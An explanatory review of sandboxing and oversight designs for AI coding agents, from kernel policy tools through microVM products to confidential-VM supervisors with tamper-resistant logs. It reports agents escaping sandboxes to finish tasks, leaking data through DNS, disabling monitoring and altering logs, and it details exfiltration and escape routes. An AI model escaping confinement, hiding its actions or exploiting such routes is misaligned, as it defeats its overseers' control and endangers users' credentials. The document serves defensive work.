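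gVisor, a Google project, is closer to a virtual machine. It runs a "user-space kernel", an ordinary host program that carries out Linux system calls itself. When the agent opens a file, the call goes to gVisor, which does most of the work and makes a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. An attacker therefore usually has to take over gVisor first, and then find a bug in the part of the host's kernel that gVisor can still call.

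In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, a demonstration on the project's own website, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three agents in separate gVisor sandboxes and also ran Docker inside gVisor. An agent with administrator rights in such a sandbox has none on the host. Wang and Zheng object that gVisor slows down build tools and can be incompatible with them, while Perot and Chen say its compatibility has improved a lot in recent years.

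Their demonstration also shows why gVisor needs a policy as much as a microVM does. One agent took a screenshot of a website but couldn't display it in the chat window, so it uploaded the picture to a temporary image-hosting service and replied with the link. The picture was harmless, but the agent could have published a confidential document the same way, even with gVisor's isolation intact.

| Mechanism | What enforces the rules | Can the confined process loosen them? | Shared code that remains exposed |
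|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock | The host's Linux kernel | No, it can only add restrictions | Nearly all of the host's kernel |
| System-call filter | The host's Linux kernel, at the start of each call | No, it can only add filters | The kernel code behind every permitted call |
| Bubblewrap | The host's Linux kernel, through a restricted view | Not without a kernel bug or help from a program outside | Most of the host's kernel, including the namespace code |
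| Seatbelt | The macOS kernel | No | Most of the macOS kernel, and any system services the profile permits |
| gVisor | gVisor's own kernel, running as a host program | No, even with administrator rights inside | gVisor, and the host-kernel code that it calls |

### Two products built around rules

Claude Code at first asked users to approve every file change, command and network connection. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 percent of the requests. Anthropic then added a sandbox that uses Seatbelt on Apple computers and bubblewrap on Linux, which cut the number of requests by 84 percent. Within the sandbox, the agent can read files, write in the project folder and use the network only where the user allows it.

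Anthropic published the code as sandbox-runtime, which other developers can use to confine their own agents. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a third-party guide, explains that the network rules list only what is permitted, while the file rules deny access and then make exceptions. A fixed set of denials also covers common ways of escaping. The operating-system tools can't filter connections by site name, so the network rules depend on a proxy. PyPI's *Sandbox Runtime (Python)*, which describes a Python version, confirms this.

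Rules of this kind can fail for reasons unrelated to the kernel. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* records a bug, since fixed, in which sandbox-runtime didn't properly block the network if the policy listed no permitted sites. A user who chose the strictest setting could therefore get less protection than one who permitted a single site. The default rules also matter. If the agent is allowed to read most files, as in Claude Code's sandbox, only the network rules prevent it from sending an SSH key to someone else.

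Anthropic acknowledges another gap in Claude Code. A process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the rules. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command unconfined, so the agent doesn't need to loosen a Seatbelt profile.

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) separate the choice of rules from the choice of isolation. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* describes an early preview in which developers write the constraints and Windows enforces them while the agent runs. One option, which GitHub's command-line coding agent already uses, restricts the files and network resources that generated code can access. Another gives the agent a session with its own identity, separate from the user's desktop and clipboard, so that a company can audit the agent and limit its access as it would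 for an employee.

Microsoft also plans a microVM option for high-risk work, such as processing sensitive data or running untrusted code. Developers could then keep the same form of policy and choose stronger isolation when a job requires it. This approach puts policy first, but it also implies that restricting a process isn't enough for every job.

### Which sandboxes developers will use

Another argument for the lighter tools is that a sandbox protects only the people who use it. In Prasakis's informal poll of 80 people, only 26 of the 68 who used coding agents (38.2 percent) ran them in a sandbox. Of the 35 who never had, 21 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good options and 9 thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

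Of the 33 current and former sandbox users, who could each name several difficulties, eight complained of having to set up tools and logins from scratch, eight of trouble with networking and ports, and seven of slow or awkward file sharing. These problems arise largely because the agent works on a separate machine. Landlock and Seatbelt mostly avoid them because the agent uses the developer's existing files and programs. They also let the agent do work it can't do in a Linux microVM, such as testing a native Mac application.

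However, only four of the 33 complained about speed, the advantage Wang and Zheng emphasize. Current users had also mostly not chosen lighter tools. Twelve used Docker's microVM product and nine used full virtual machines, while seven used nono, though respondents could select more than one.

The respondents are too few and too security-minded for the survey to be conclusive, and Prasakis expects adoption among developers generally to be lower. The survey is also biased in the other direction, because seven of the people who said they had never used a sandbox explained that the one built into their coding agent was sufficient. If they are counted as users, the share rises to 33 of 68, just under half.

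Prasakis himself responded to the survey by building an easier microVM sandbox, SideKernel. He turned the three main difficulties into 23 tests and applied them to his own tool and four others:

| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Setup (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
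| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

A sandbox passed a test if it had a built-in way to do the task, however inconvenient. Every test counted equally, so pasting an image into the chat counted as much as restricting the agent to a list of sites. SideKernel can therefore share the top score without a built-in way to restrict the agent to a list of sites or show which sites it has contacted. These are two of the controls that matter most to people who put policy first.

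Prasakis wrote the tests, built one of the products and did all the scoring. He tried to limit the bias by fixing the criteria in advance and asking only whether a feature existed. But he chose which features to test, and no independent users tried the tools. The comparison also includes no sandbox based on Landlock or Seatbelt, so it can't show whether those are easier to use. It does show that microVM products differ widely in convenience, which suggests better design could remove some of the difficulties.

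### When the shared kernel fails

The main objection to the lighter tools is that they rely on a shared kernel to enforce policy. An agent that takes over that kernel can ignore Landlock's rulesets and the system-call filters, and it can also take over Sandlock's supervisor, which runs on the same kernel. In *The Sandboxing Manifesto*, thereliabilityengineering refuses to call anything that relies on the host's kernel a "sandbox", including system-call filters, namespaces and user-space kernels such as gVisor.

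That definition is too strict, since a literal reading would also exclude Firecracker, which relies on the host's kernel for KVM. The real difference is that hostile code can reach far more of the host's kernel under Landlock than it can from inside a microVM.

The more careful advocates of policy accept the objection. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel bugs from their threat model and say that a microVM "remains the right answer" for hostile programs from several customers on one machine. decodebytes also recommends a microVM for adversarial code, and suggests using both a policy and a microVM where both dangers exist.

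How often an agent will try to break out remains in dispute. decodebytes argues that most damage comes from well-meaning agents that misread a task or take an overconfident shortcut, but gives no figures. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to finish the job they had been given, so good intentions don't guarantee that an agent stays inside. As models get better at finding software bugs, it becomes riskier to assume that an agent isn't trying to escape, even for a developer whom no attacker is targeting.

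The policy-first side is right about mistakes and about injected text that aims to steal credentials. An attacker who can get a token by asking for it has little reason to use a kernel exploit. The case for a separate kernel is much stronger for malicious packages and other code from strangers, and for cloud services with many customers. Whoever writes a malicious package can include an exploit for a known kernel bug and run it on every machine that installs the package.

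Policy code can itself be the weak point. Anthropic says the hypervisor, system-call filters and gVisor in its products have been dependable, but its own proxy, which blocks all but permitted sites, allowed files to be stolen. The program that enforces the policy therefore needs at least as much scrutiny as the virtual machine, and it usually has a much shorter track record.

decodebytes suggests constraining the agent inside the microVM, with rules that the guest's kernel enforces. This works against mistakes and ordinary malware, and it can protect individual files within the guest. But an agent that controls the guest kernel can remove those rules, so any rule meant to constrain such an agent has to apply outside the guest, where its requests reach the host.

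## The case for enforcing policy on the host, outside the agent's machine

Security engineers met this problem long before AI agents existed. In 1972, James Anderson wrote the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer even though some of them might write hostile programs. The study describes a "reference monitor", a checker that stands between programs and everything they could use, and sets three requirements for building one:

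- Programs can't reach a file, device or connection without going through the checker.
- Programs can't tamper with the checker.
- The checker is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

A checker inside the agent's own virtual machine can't meet the requirement to resist tampering, because an agent that controls the guest kernel can disable it. If the checker runs on the host, the agent can't reach its memory and can only send it messages, unless the agent escapes the virtual machine. If the operator also leaves out the network card, the agent can send data only through channels that host programs serve, and the host can refuse whatever arrives there. The operator can then check a handful of channels instead of having to anticipate every system call that might open a connection.

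But the virtual machine doesn't keep the checker small. The messages are web requests, encrypted connections and sets of file changes, and the checker has to interpret them correctly even when they come from a hostile agent.

### Starting the job in Tracekit Box

Tracekit Box, which Ghosh published in October 2026, follows this principle more strictly than most products. Each job gets its own Firecracker microVM with no network card. A background program on the host, the daemon, starts the microVM and provides the controlled routes out of it. For each command, connection or file change, the daemon sends a request to the signer, a separate program that the guest cannot reach. The signer allows or refuses the request under its own policy and adds a cryptographically signed entry to a record.

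The only link between guest and host is vsock, on which the daemon uses three ports. The host uses the first to send commands to a helper program in the guest and to collect files. The guest uses the second for all its outbound connections. The third gives the guest its settings at startup, and the daemon closes it after a single use.

For the example job, the developer lists the sites the agent may contact, including the package registry, GitHub and the model's provider, and names the credentials it may use. The daemon then copies the project to a virtual disk. It leaves out files that usually hold credentials, such as those named `.env` or ending in `.pem`, and the `.git` folder, which contains the project's history and hooks. It also refuses any file that contains the value of a named credential.

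Next, the developer starts the agent with a command on the host. The signer sees the full command before it runs, and the daemon makes sure that the same command is the one that runs. For example, some environment variables make a familiar program load extra code, so "run the tests" could do something else. The daemon refuses such variables when they come with a command and shows the signer any others.

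After that, the agent can start any number of programs inside the guest without further decisions. If a script runs a hundred commands, the record contains one decision, plus whatever those commands did at the exits. Ghosh accepts this because an action must cross an exit before it can cause harm outside the microVM.

### Downloading the package

An egress proxy is a program outside the guest through which all the guest's outbound connections must pass. When the agent's installer wants a file from pypi.org, the main registry of Python packages, the connection goes through these steps:

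1. The installer sends its request to a forwarder in the guest, which passes it over vsock to the proxy on the host. The guest never looks up the site's internet address itself.
2. The proxy finds pypi.org on the list of permitted sites and looks up its address once.
3. It refuses the connection if the address belongs to the host, a private network or a cloud provider's metadata service, from which machines in a cloud can often obtain credentials.
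4. It asks the signer, which allows or refuses the connection and records the decision.
5. It connects to the address it has just checked.
6. The installer begins an encrypted session with a message that names the site it wants. The proxy compares that name with the one in the original request before it forwards anything.

The single lookup prevents DNS rebinding, an attack in which a site's owner can point its name to a harmless address at first and to an internal one a moment later. A proxy that looked up the name once to check it and again to connect could reach an address inside the company's network.

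The proxy must compare the names in the last step because one server often hosts many sites, so a program could request a permitted site from the proxy and then request a different one from the server. The proxy cannot compare an encrypted name, so it refuses sessions that encrypt it, which may break Chromium-based browsers.

This comparison leaves a gap. The web request inside the encrypted session also names a site, but by default the proxy reads that request only for sites where it has to insert a credential. For other sites, it can't check whether the two names match. Some servers accept mismatched names, and an agent might use such a server to reach a site that isn't on the list. A stricter setting makes the proxy read traffic to every permitted site, but this breaks programs that accept only a site's original certificate.

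### Asking a person about an unlisted site

Suppose the package's installer also tries to download a file from a site that isn't on the list. The proxy first checks with the signer. If the signer allows the connection, the proxy holds it for up to two minutes while a person on the host decides, using a command that nothing in the guest can run. If nobody answers, the connection fails.

The proxy doesn't look up the site's address until both have agreed, because a lookup can leak data. Computers find a site's address through DNS, the internet's directory of names, and a request for `secret-text.example.com` reaches whatever server the owner of `example.com` runs. An agent can therefore send out a stolen key by looking up made-up names that each contain a small piece of it. The OpenAI research agent that reached an outside chatbot got past its network filter through DNS. In Tracekit Box, the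 guest can't make DNS queries.

These approvals should cause less fatigue than Claude Code's original prompts, since a person has to answer only when the agent wants to reach a new site. The proxy also allows at most 16 unanswered requests at a time and 30 new ones per minute, so a hostile agent can't hide one suspicious request among thousands. But 30 a minute is still far more than anyone can consider carefully, and the person has to decide from the site's name and port, without seeing what the agent will send there.

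### Opening the pull request

The agent needs the GitHub token to open the pull request. Tracekit Box keeps the real token on the host and gives the agent a placeholder, a useless string made up of a label and 32 random digits. When the developer starts the job, they bind the real token to exact sites, such as api.github.com, and to one header, a labelled line at the top of a web request.

The agent's tools use the placeholder as if it were the token. When a request to api.github.com carries the placeholder in the right header, the proxy replaces it with the real token and records the replacement. If the agent puts the placeholder in another header or in the text of a comment, the proxy blocks the request. The proxy also removes the token from GitHub's replies, in case the site repeats it. The proxy handles the model's key the same way, so an ordinary model client can run in the guest without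 holding the key.

To do this, the proxy must be able to read encrypted traffic. It creates a certificate authority for each microVM, and the guest's programs trust that authority. The authority's certificates are valid only for sites that have a credential bound to them. On other encrypted connections, the proxy can't stop the agent from sending the placeholder, but the placeholder is useless to the recipient.

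Ghosh notes that programs were kept away from the credentials they use before AI agents existed, and other agent sandboxes do this too. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, runs a proxy outside its sandboxes that adds credentials to matching requests. All these systems prevent an attacker from stealing the token and using it later from another computer, but a hijacked agent can still use it during the job for anything GitHub lets the token do.

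### Returning the changed files

The agent's edits come back as a patch, a text file that lists the changes to each file. The helper in the guest compares the finished project with the original copy, and the daemon saves the resulting patch when the microVM stops. The edits don't reach the developer's real files until the developer runs a separate command to apply the patch.

The agent can influence every byte of the patch, so the daemon treats the patch as hostile input. It reads the patch with a strict parser and checks that Git reads it the same way. If the two readings differed, the signer could approve one set of files while another set changed. The daemon then builds the new versions in a scratch folder, with the user's Git settings switched off so that the patch can't trigger any of the user's scripts.

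The signer decides on every file before the daemon writes any of them. The daemon also checks that nobody has changed the project in the meantime, then writes each file itself. If a write fails partway through, the daemon lists the files it has already changed but doesn't restore them.

Changes to some files need the developer's explicit consent, including the workflow files that a build server runs, code editor settings that can start tasks, and Tracekit Box's own configuration. An agent that could change that configuration unnoticed could choose the rules for its next job. Patches can't change the `.git` folder, so the agent can't plant a Git hook there.

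Ordinary source files can still contain malicious code, and the developer will probably run it. Ghosh addresses this in an example for GitHub's build servers by splitting the work into three jobs. The first runs the agent in a microVM. Another runs the code the agent wrote and holds no secrets, and the remaining job has permission to change the project but runs none of the project's code. A developer who applies the patch on a laptop and runs the tests there doesn't get this protection.

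### When the signer is missing

A checker that lets requests through when it breaks doesn't meet Anderson's first requirement, since an agent could bypass the check by crashing it. Tracekit Box therefore "fails closed". The daemon won't start without a signer unless the operator explicitly chooses to run without records. If the signer stops responding during a job, the daemon refuses every new command, connection and file change. It also stops the microVM if it can't save certain important records, such as a blocked attempt to misuse a credential.

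A drawback of failing closed is that if the daemon crashes, the developer can no longer apply the agent's patch or export the record, so an hour's work may be lost.

The signer can also send the daemon a command to pause or kill a microVM after suspicious activity. The daemon usually receives these commands by polling the signer, every two seconds in the first minute and every 15 seconds after that. An agent with an open connection could send a lot of data in 15 seconds.

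At the end, the developer can export the record as a file that anyone can check offline. The check shows whether someone changed an entry after it was signed, but not whether the agent's work was correct or harmless. Ghosh publishes one such record, with 102 entries, but a person produced it by typing commands, so it shows how the system records events and not how an agent behaves. The signer's default rules put a warning on all 39 connections it decided on, including a routine package download, so the warnings wouldn't help a reviewer find a suspicious one.

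### What the tests covered

Ghosh ran 13 end-to-end checks with real microVMs, each testing one typical case, and all passed. In one, the guest installed a Python package from the registry. Others confirmed that the guest had no network card and that the proxy refused a cloud metadata address, replaced a placeholder in the right header, and blocked it in another.

Fuzzing covered many more cases by feeding the code huge numbers of altered and malformed inputs and watching for failures. Ghosh wrote 15 fuzz targets, each testing a property that should hold for any input. One tests that the daemon's parser found every file that Git finds in an accepted patch.

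Fuzzing found nine faults, and Ghosh fixed all of them. The most serious could have exposed a real credential. The guest could send a request whose first line named an attacker's site in an unusual format. The proxy did not detect the site name, so it accepted the request, inserted the real credential, and sent the request to the permitted site. A server there that routes requests by their first line could have passed the credential on to the attacker, while the record showed only the permitted site.

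Six of the nine faults were in the egress proxy, which supports the concern about size. Tracekit Box has about 25,600 lines of code, not counting tests. About 3,100 run in the guest, where the daemon doesn't trust them, and more than 22,000 run on the host, in addition to the signer, Firecracker and the host's kernel. This is far more than anyone can analyze completely, so the design meets Anderson's first two requirements much better than his third. Fuzzing and review reduce the number of bugs but can't show that none remain.

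Nobody has yet tested the sandbox by telling a capable agent to escape from it. The end-to-end attacks were scripts that each tried a known escape route, whereas a good attacker would look for one that the designer forgot. Ghosh also hasn't measured performance, so we don't know how much delay the signer adds to each connection or how fast the proxy runs under load. All the tests ran on single hosts with a handful of microVMs.

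The first version also lacks an important protection, because it runs Firecracker without the jailer, the program that normally confines the VMM process. An agent that took over Firecracker would still be restricted by Firecracker's system-call filter, but it would have the same user account as the daemon and might therefore get access to the credentials that the design is meant to protect.

### Docker Sandboxes

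Docker sells a more convenient version of the same arrangement. Docker's *Isolation layers* lists five protections: the hypervisor, the network, a separate Docker Engine, the workspace and the credential proxy. The guest's outbound web traffic goes through a proxy on the host, which allows a connection only if a rule permits its destination. A resolver inside the sandbox handles DNS queries and applies the same network rules.

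Agents often need to build and run containers. They do this through Docker Engine, a background program that has administrator rights on most machines. An agent with access to the host's engine could start a container with the host's whole disk attached. Docker therefore runs a separate engine inside each microVM, with no connection to the host's.

For the workspace, Docker offers three choices:

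- **Direct mount.** The agent edits the developer's real files, and its changes appear on the host at once. The standard `sbx run` command does this with the current folder by default.
- **Clone mode.** The guest can read the developer's project but not change it. The agent works on a private copy, and the developer fetches its changes through Git and decides whether to merge them.
- **No shared folder.** The agent works only with files inside the guest.

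With a direct mount, no host program checks a change before accepting it, even if the change is a new Git hook. Docker also warns about hard links, which are additional names for the same file. If a project file is a hard link to a file elsewhere on the disk, the agent can change that outside file. The file-access rules don't prevent this because they check only the path in the project.

Clone mode is much closer to Tracekit Box's patch. It stops the agent from changing the project but not from reading it, so an `.env` file full of passwords is still visible. Tracekit Box leaves such files out of the guest, though it recognizes them mainly by name.

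Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar use of placeholders. The host's password store holds the real key, the guest gets only a placeholder such as "proxy-managed", and the proxy adds the key to requests for a fixed set of sites. GitHub's set has six, including the site where users publish snippets of text. Ghosh's comparison of agent sandboxes credits only Tracekit Box with keeping keys out of the sandbox, but it doesn't include Docker's product.

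Docker also has an experimental option for keys that don't fit the usual pattern. With it, the proxy replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in a request to a permitted site, including the body. This is useful for services that take a key in the body, but it seems risky with any site that stores what it receives. The agent could post the placeholder as a comment, the proxy would replace it with the real key, and anyone who could read the comment could copy the key. Tracekit Box prevents this by limiting each credential to one header.

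Docker's product handles SSH keys differently. By default, it connects the guest to the developer's SSH agent, a host program that holds private keys and signs with them on request. Programs in the guest can't copy a key, but they can request signatures, including those that prove who wrote a code change. A hijacked AI agent could therefore sign a malicious commit in the developer's name if the host's SSH agent has the signing key loaded.

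Several other features cross the boundary. The guest can put text on the host's clipboard, so an agent could plant a command and wait for the developer to paste it. Sandboxes can share a folder of saved instructions and scripts, and Docker warns that a sandbox with write access to it can change what an agent in another sandbox later uses. Developers can also connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside programs. Some of these tools run on the host with the host's permissions, and Docker tells users to treat them as trusted. Each feature is reasonable by itself, but it adds another way out of the sandbox to check, and a web proxy doesn't cover routes such as the clipboard.

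### NVIDIA OpenShell

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source system for running agents, stores the rules in one component and enforces them in another. *How OpenShell Works*, as of May 2026, describes a gateway that stores the policies and credential records for many sandboxes, and a supervisor inside each sandbox. The supervisor starts first, gets its rules from the gateway and launches the agent as a restricted process without administrator rights. It also runs the proxy that checks outbound requests, and sends its logs to the gateway.

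The gateway creates sandboxes through compute drivers, each of which handles one kind of isolation. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers*, from June, lists drivers for Docker, Podman (another container program), Kubernetes and microVMs. A company can keep its policies when it moves from containers to microVMs, but it has to choose the microVM driver itself because the gateway never selects it automatically.

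In that June version, using a microVM didn't move enforcement to the host. The supervisor, which ran inside the guest with the agent, was mainly responsible for forcing traffic through the proxy. Firewall rules on the host blocked the guest from the host's other services but let it reach the internet. An agent that exploited a bug in the guest kernel could probably have disabled the supervisor, read the credentials the gateway had sent it and connected to any site. The gateway's copy of the policy would have remained intact but unenforced.

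The restrictions on the agent made such an attack harder, since the agent started without the administrator rights that Docker's product gives it. But those restrictions relied on the guest's kernel. NVIDIA accurately advertised OpenShell at its launch in March 2026 as "out-of-process" enforcement, but a checker can run outside the agent's process and still share its kernel.

The design has since changed. NVIDIA now describes a supervisor that enforces policy outside the agent's "workload" and inserts real credentials only after a request passes its checks. The supervisor can also apply different rules to different requests to the same service, for example by letting the agent read from an API but not write to it. NVIDIA's *Installation*, from November, describes separate software images for the supervisor and the sandbox, and requests from a sandbox can't change which images the gateway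 uses. This suggests a firmer separation than before, but separate images can still run on one kernel, so an operator who uses the microVM driver should check whether the supervisor runs inside or outside the virtual machine.

OpenShell also differs from Tracekit Box when a component fails. In the May design, a supervisor that couldn't get new rules from the gateway kept using the last ones that worked. This lets the agent keep working during an outage, but an operator who has just removed a permission can't be sure the change has taken effect. According to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, in later versions (0.1.6 onward) the gateway refuses to start without authentication, and OpenShell logs every decision to allow or deny a request.

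When an agent needs more access, it can ask the supervisor, as HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* reports. OpenShell's "policy prover" helps to judge these proposals. It uses formal logic to prove that a proposed policy stays within limits set by the operator, or to find a specific action that would exceed them. This is more reliable than reading a long policy and trying to imagine its effects, but it covers only the permissions represented in the prover's model.

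Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports NVIDIA's own test of this process. In ten half-hour sessions and two two-hour sessions, agents tried to get permission to write to a protected GitHub project. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the project.

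The result supports having a fixed check behind any reviewer, human or AI, since an attacker needs only one wrong approval. But the approved proposal was malformed, so OpenShell may have rejected it for its format rather than for the access it would have granted. The test also focused on persuading a reviewer, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent could attack the supervisor directly.

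### How the three designs compare

| | Tracekit Box | Docker Sandboxes | NVIDIA OpenShell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rules are stored | On the host, with the daemon and the signer | On the host, or centrally for a whole organization | In the gateway |
| Who enforces them | The daemon and its proxy on the host, after asking the signer | The hypervisor and a proxy on the host | A supervisor for each sandbox, which ran inside the guest in the June 2026 microVM design |
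| Where credentials live | On the host, with placeholders in the guest | In the host's password store, with placeholders in the guest, and SSH keys that the guest can use but not copy | In the gateway's records or a separate secret store, with the supervisor inserting them into requests |
| What is recorded | Signed entries for host-started commands, connections, uses of credentials and file changes | The sites each sandbox contacted, going by Prasakis's feature tests | Each decision to allow or deny a request |

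All three designs depend on a trustworthy host. The daemon in Tracekit Box accepts instructions from any program that runs under the developer's user account, so malware on the laptop could approve connections for the agent. In the setup Ghosh tested, the signer also ran under the developer's account, so such malware could have forged entries in the record. Running the signer under a separate account makes forgery harder, but an administrator of the host can still forge entries. A company that rents its hosts from a cloud provider must also trust the provider.

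## The case for distrusting the host as well

A supervisor on the host is only as safe as the host. Anyone who takes over the host's kernel, including an agent that has escaped from its virtual machine, can read the supervisor's memory, copy the real credentials, change the rules and rewrite the logs. Abdollahi and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, published Airlock in November 2026 to address this problem.

 

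Some researchers assume that the host may be malicious and may even work with the agent. They consider the danger practical because agents have already escaped from containers and virtual machines, and some have disabled monitoring or altered logs to hide what they did.

One proposal is to give the supervisor its own virtual machine, which the processor protects from both the agent and the host. The host still supplies memory and processor time and can switch the machine off, but it can't read or change what is inside.

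### Confidential virtual machines

An ordinary virtual machine protects the host from the guest, but the host's hypervisor can still give itself access to any page of the guest's memory because it maintains the host's address table. Encrypting the disk and network traffic doesn't protect data in memory, because a program needs its data in readable form while it works on them. Confidential computing, as Arm's *Protecting AI with Confidential Computing* describes it, protects data during processing. In a confidential VM, the processor protects the guest's memory even from the host's own software. AMD, Intel and Arm each have a version of this technology.

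Arm's older protection, TrustZone, splits the processor into a normal and a secure world. Linaro, which develops software for Arm chips, explains that the secure world is a single fixed area, usually under the device maker's control. It cannot accommodate many customers who trust neither each other nor the host. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) therefore has four worlds, described in *RealmEye* (2026), a paper on monitoring confidential VMs. The host and its hypervisor run in the Normal world, and the device maker's services run in the Secure world. Confidential VMs, which Arm calls realms, run in the Realm world. Firmware in the Root world switches between the other three.

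The processor tracks which world owns each page of physical memory and blocks the host from pages that belong to realms. A small piece of firmware, the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), controls each realm's address table in place of the hypervisor. When a realm needs memory, the host supplies a page, and the RMM transfers it to the Realm world before adding it to the table. The RMM also hides the realm's processor state whenever the host takes over the processor.

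This protection also hinders honest operators. *RealmEye* notes that the standard interface offers no way to monitor a realm's memory while it runs, so security tools on the host can't look inside a misbehaving agent's machine.

### Checking what the host started

A user who distrusts the host needs evidence that it started the right software. The host could load an altered supervisor, or run the real one in an ordinary virtual machine and read its memory. Attestation lets the user check this before sending any credentials:

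1. As the host loads the realm, the RMM computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the initial contents, including the kernel and its settings.
2. The user sends the realm a random number.
3. The realm obtains a signed report from the platform that contains the hash and the random number.
4. The user checks the signature and the number, and compares the hash with that of the expected software.

The random number prevents the host from reusing an old report. But the report describes how the realm started, so it would not show that an attacker had since exploited a bug in genuine software.

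Attestation covers a machine's initial code but not the channels through which data can leave, as Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sharing is caring*. Confidential VMs normally share some memory with the host, because virtual disks and network cards work through it, so customers have to trust the code inside the VM to put nothing secret there. This gap matters more for agents than for most programs, because an agent writes much of its code during the job and nobody can check that code in advance.

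Their system, MICA, lets the user check the channels too. Each realm gives the RMM a list of the memory it may share and with which realms. The RMM compares the lists from both realms, removes any sharing they don't permit, and refuses later changes to the lists. MICA adds about 3,700 lines of code to the RMM, or 7 percent, and installing a list took about 1.5 seconds in the tests.

### Airlock's two machines

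Airlock puts the agent and its tools in one realm and the supervisor, adapted from OpenShell, in another. The agent's realm may share memory only with the supervisor's. The RMM gives both realms access to one shared area, 32 MB in the tests, and blocks the host from accessing it. All the agent's files and connections go through a virtual file device and a virtual socket device that use this area. Programs in the supervisor's realm serve both devices.

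Each side also has to signal the other when a request is waiting. Virtual machines usually send these signals through the host. Airlock adds an RMM call that delivers them directly, so the host can't forge them.

In the coding job, the package installer's connection goes through the socket device to the supervisor, which checks the destination and opens the real connection using a network card that the host has assigned to the supervisor's realm. The agent gets a placeholder for the GitHub token. Airlock keeps the real token in the supervisor's realm, whereas Tracekit Box and Docker keep it on the host, where an intruder could find it. Even if the agent found another route to the network, it would have no credentials to use there.

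The file device holds the agent's whole file system. Requests to it name files, unlike requests to a virtual disk, so the supervisor's realm can check each path against the file policy. A rule that grants access to a folder covers everything inside it, so a user who lets the agent write to the entire project may also let it write Git hooks.

These file rules have a subtler weakness because they depend on which user account makes a request, and the kernel in the agent's realm supplies that information. The user's rules apply to the agent's account, while rules that come with Airlock apply to the administrator's. An agent that controlled its kernel could apparently label its requests as the administrator's and gain whatever access the administrator's rules allow. It still couldn't name a file outside the exported folder, so secrets are safer if kept out of that folder.

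The supervisor's realm is also far larger than the small checker Anderson had in mind. It contains a full Linux kernel, the supervisor, the policy engines and the programs that serve the devices. If the agent exploits a bug in one of these and takes over the realm, it also gains control of the rules and credentials, though the designers wanted the logs to survive even then.

### A ledger that the agent cannot rewrite

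A program in the supervisor's realm records the policies in force, decisions about files, the connections the agent requests and outgoing traffic. Each record contains a hash of the one before, so changing an old record breaks the chain. The hashes aren't enough by themselves, because an attacker who controls the realm could rebuild the entire chain.

The program therefore sends its records in batches to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but doesn't change or remove old ones. An attacker who takes over the supervisor's realm can add false entries but can't alter earlier ones. The chain begins with the realm's attestation report, which ties the records to the software that wrote them. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that a booking website could use this evidence to check that a request came from an agent confined under a known policy.

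The supervisor holds each new HTTPS connection until the ledger confirms the connection's record, because data can't be recalled once sent. Without the wait, an agent could send out the project, take over the supervisor's realm and delete the record before it reached the ledger.

File operations are too frequent for each one to wait for the ledger. One run made 236,000 file requests. At the ledger's median response time of 213 milliseconds, waiting for each request in turn would have added about 14 hours. The supervisor's realm instead serves file requests immediately and sends their records every two seconds by default. It also combines the reads and writes of an open file into one record.

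Unencrypted web requests and DNS queries don't wait either, although DNS queries can carry stolen data. An attacker who took over the supervisor's realm could erase the last few seconds of these records. Each ledger entry holds at most 8 KiB, so in busy periods some details exist only in the local copy, which the attacker could delete. The records also include each connection's destination but not the data the agent sent.

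Because of the wait, the agent can't open new HTTPS connections, including those to its model, if the ledger service is unavailable.

### Measurements without the real hardware

Abdollahi and colleagues report that no commercial processor with CCA was available when they wrote the paper. They checked that Airlock worked in QEMU, which emulates the missing features, and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, an inexpensive development board. The board's processor lacks CCA, so they used OpenCCA, software that imitates the realms. The results approximate Airlock's speed and do not test the hardware's protection.

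Suitable chips may be arriving. The Airlock paper names Nvidia's Vera and Microsoft's Cobalt processors as possible platforms. *Nvidia begins shipping Vera CPU for AI data centres* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the first deliveries of Vera in September, and *Azure Cobalt 200* (Spcnet.it, 2026) reported in November that machines with Microsoft's new chip were generally available. However, customers can't use realms until the firmware, hypervisor and cloud service also support them.

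On the board, signaling directly between the two realms instead of through the host cut the median round trip from 38.5 to 9.9 microseconds. The socket device was slightly faster than an ordinary local socket for very short messages, at 30.9 versus 35.3 microseconds. For 256 KB messages, its round trip took more than twice as long as the ordinary socket's, and its throughput was 51 to 70 percent lower. Its lowest throughput, 4.1 gigabits per second, still exceeded the 2.5 gigabits per second of the board's network card.

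The file device's cost depended on how programs used it. The baseline here is a realm with direct access to its own disk:

| Access pattern | Change with Airlock |
|---|---|
| Reads from the cache in memory | Within 1% |
| Writes to the cache | No measurable difference |
| Direct reads from disk | 3–6% lower throughput |
| Direct writes in 1 MB blocks | 10% lower throughput |
| Direct writes in 4 KB blocks | 13% lower throughput, 14% higher latency |
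| 4 KB writes, each forced to disk before the next | 35% lower throughput, 2.5 times the latency |

The paper's abstract puts the loss of file-system performance under 15 percent, but that figure leaves out the last row. Databases often force writes to disk in this way so that a power failure doesn't destroy data.

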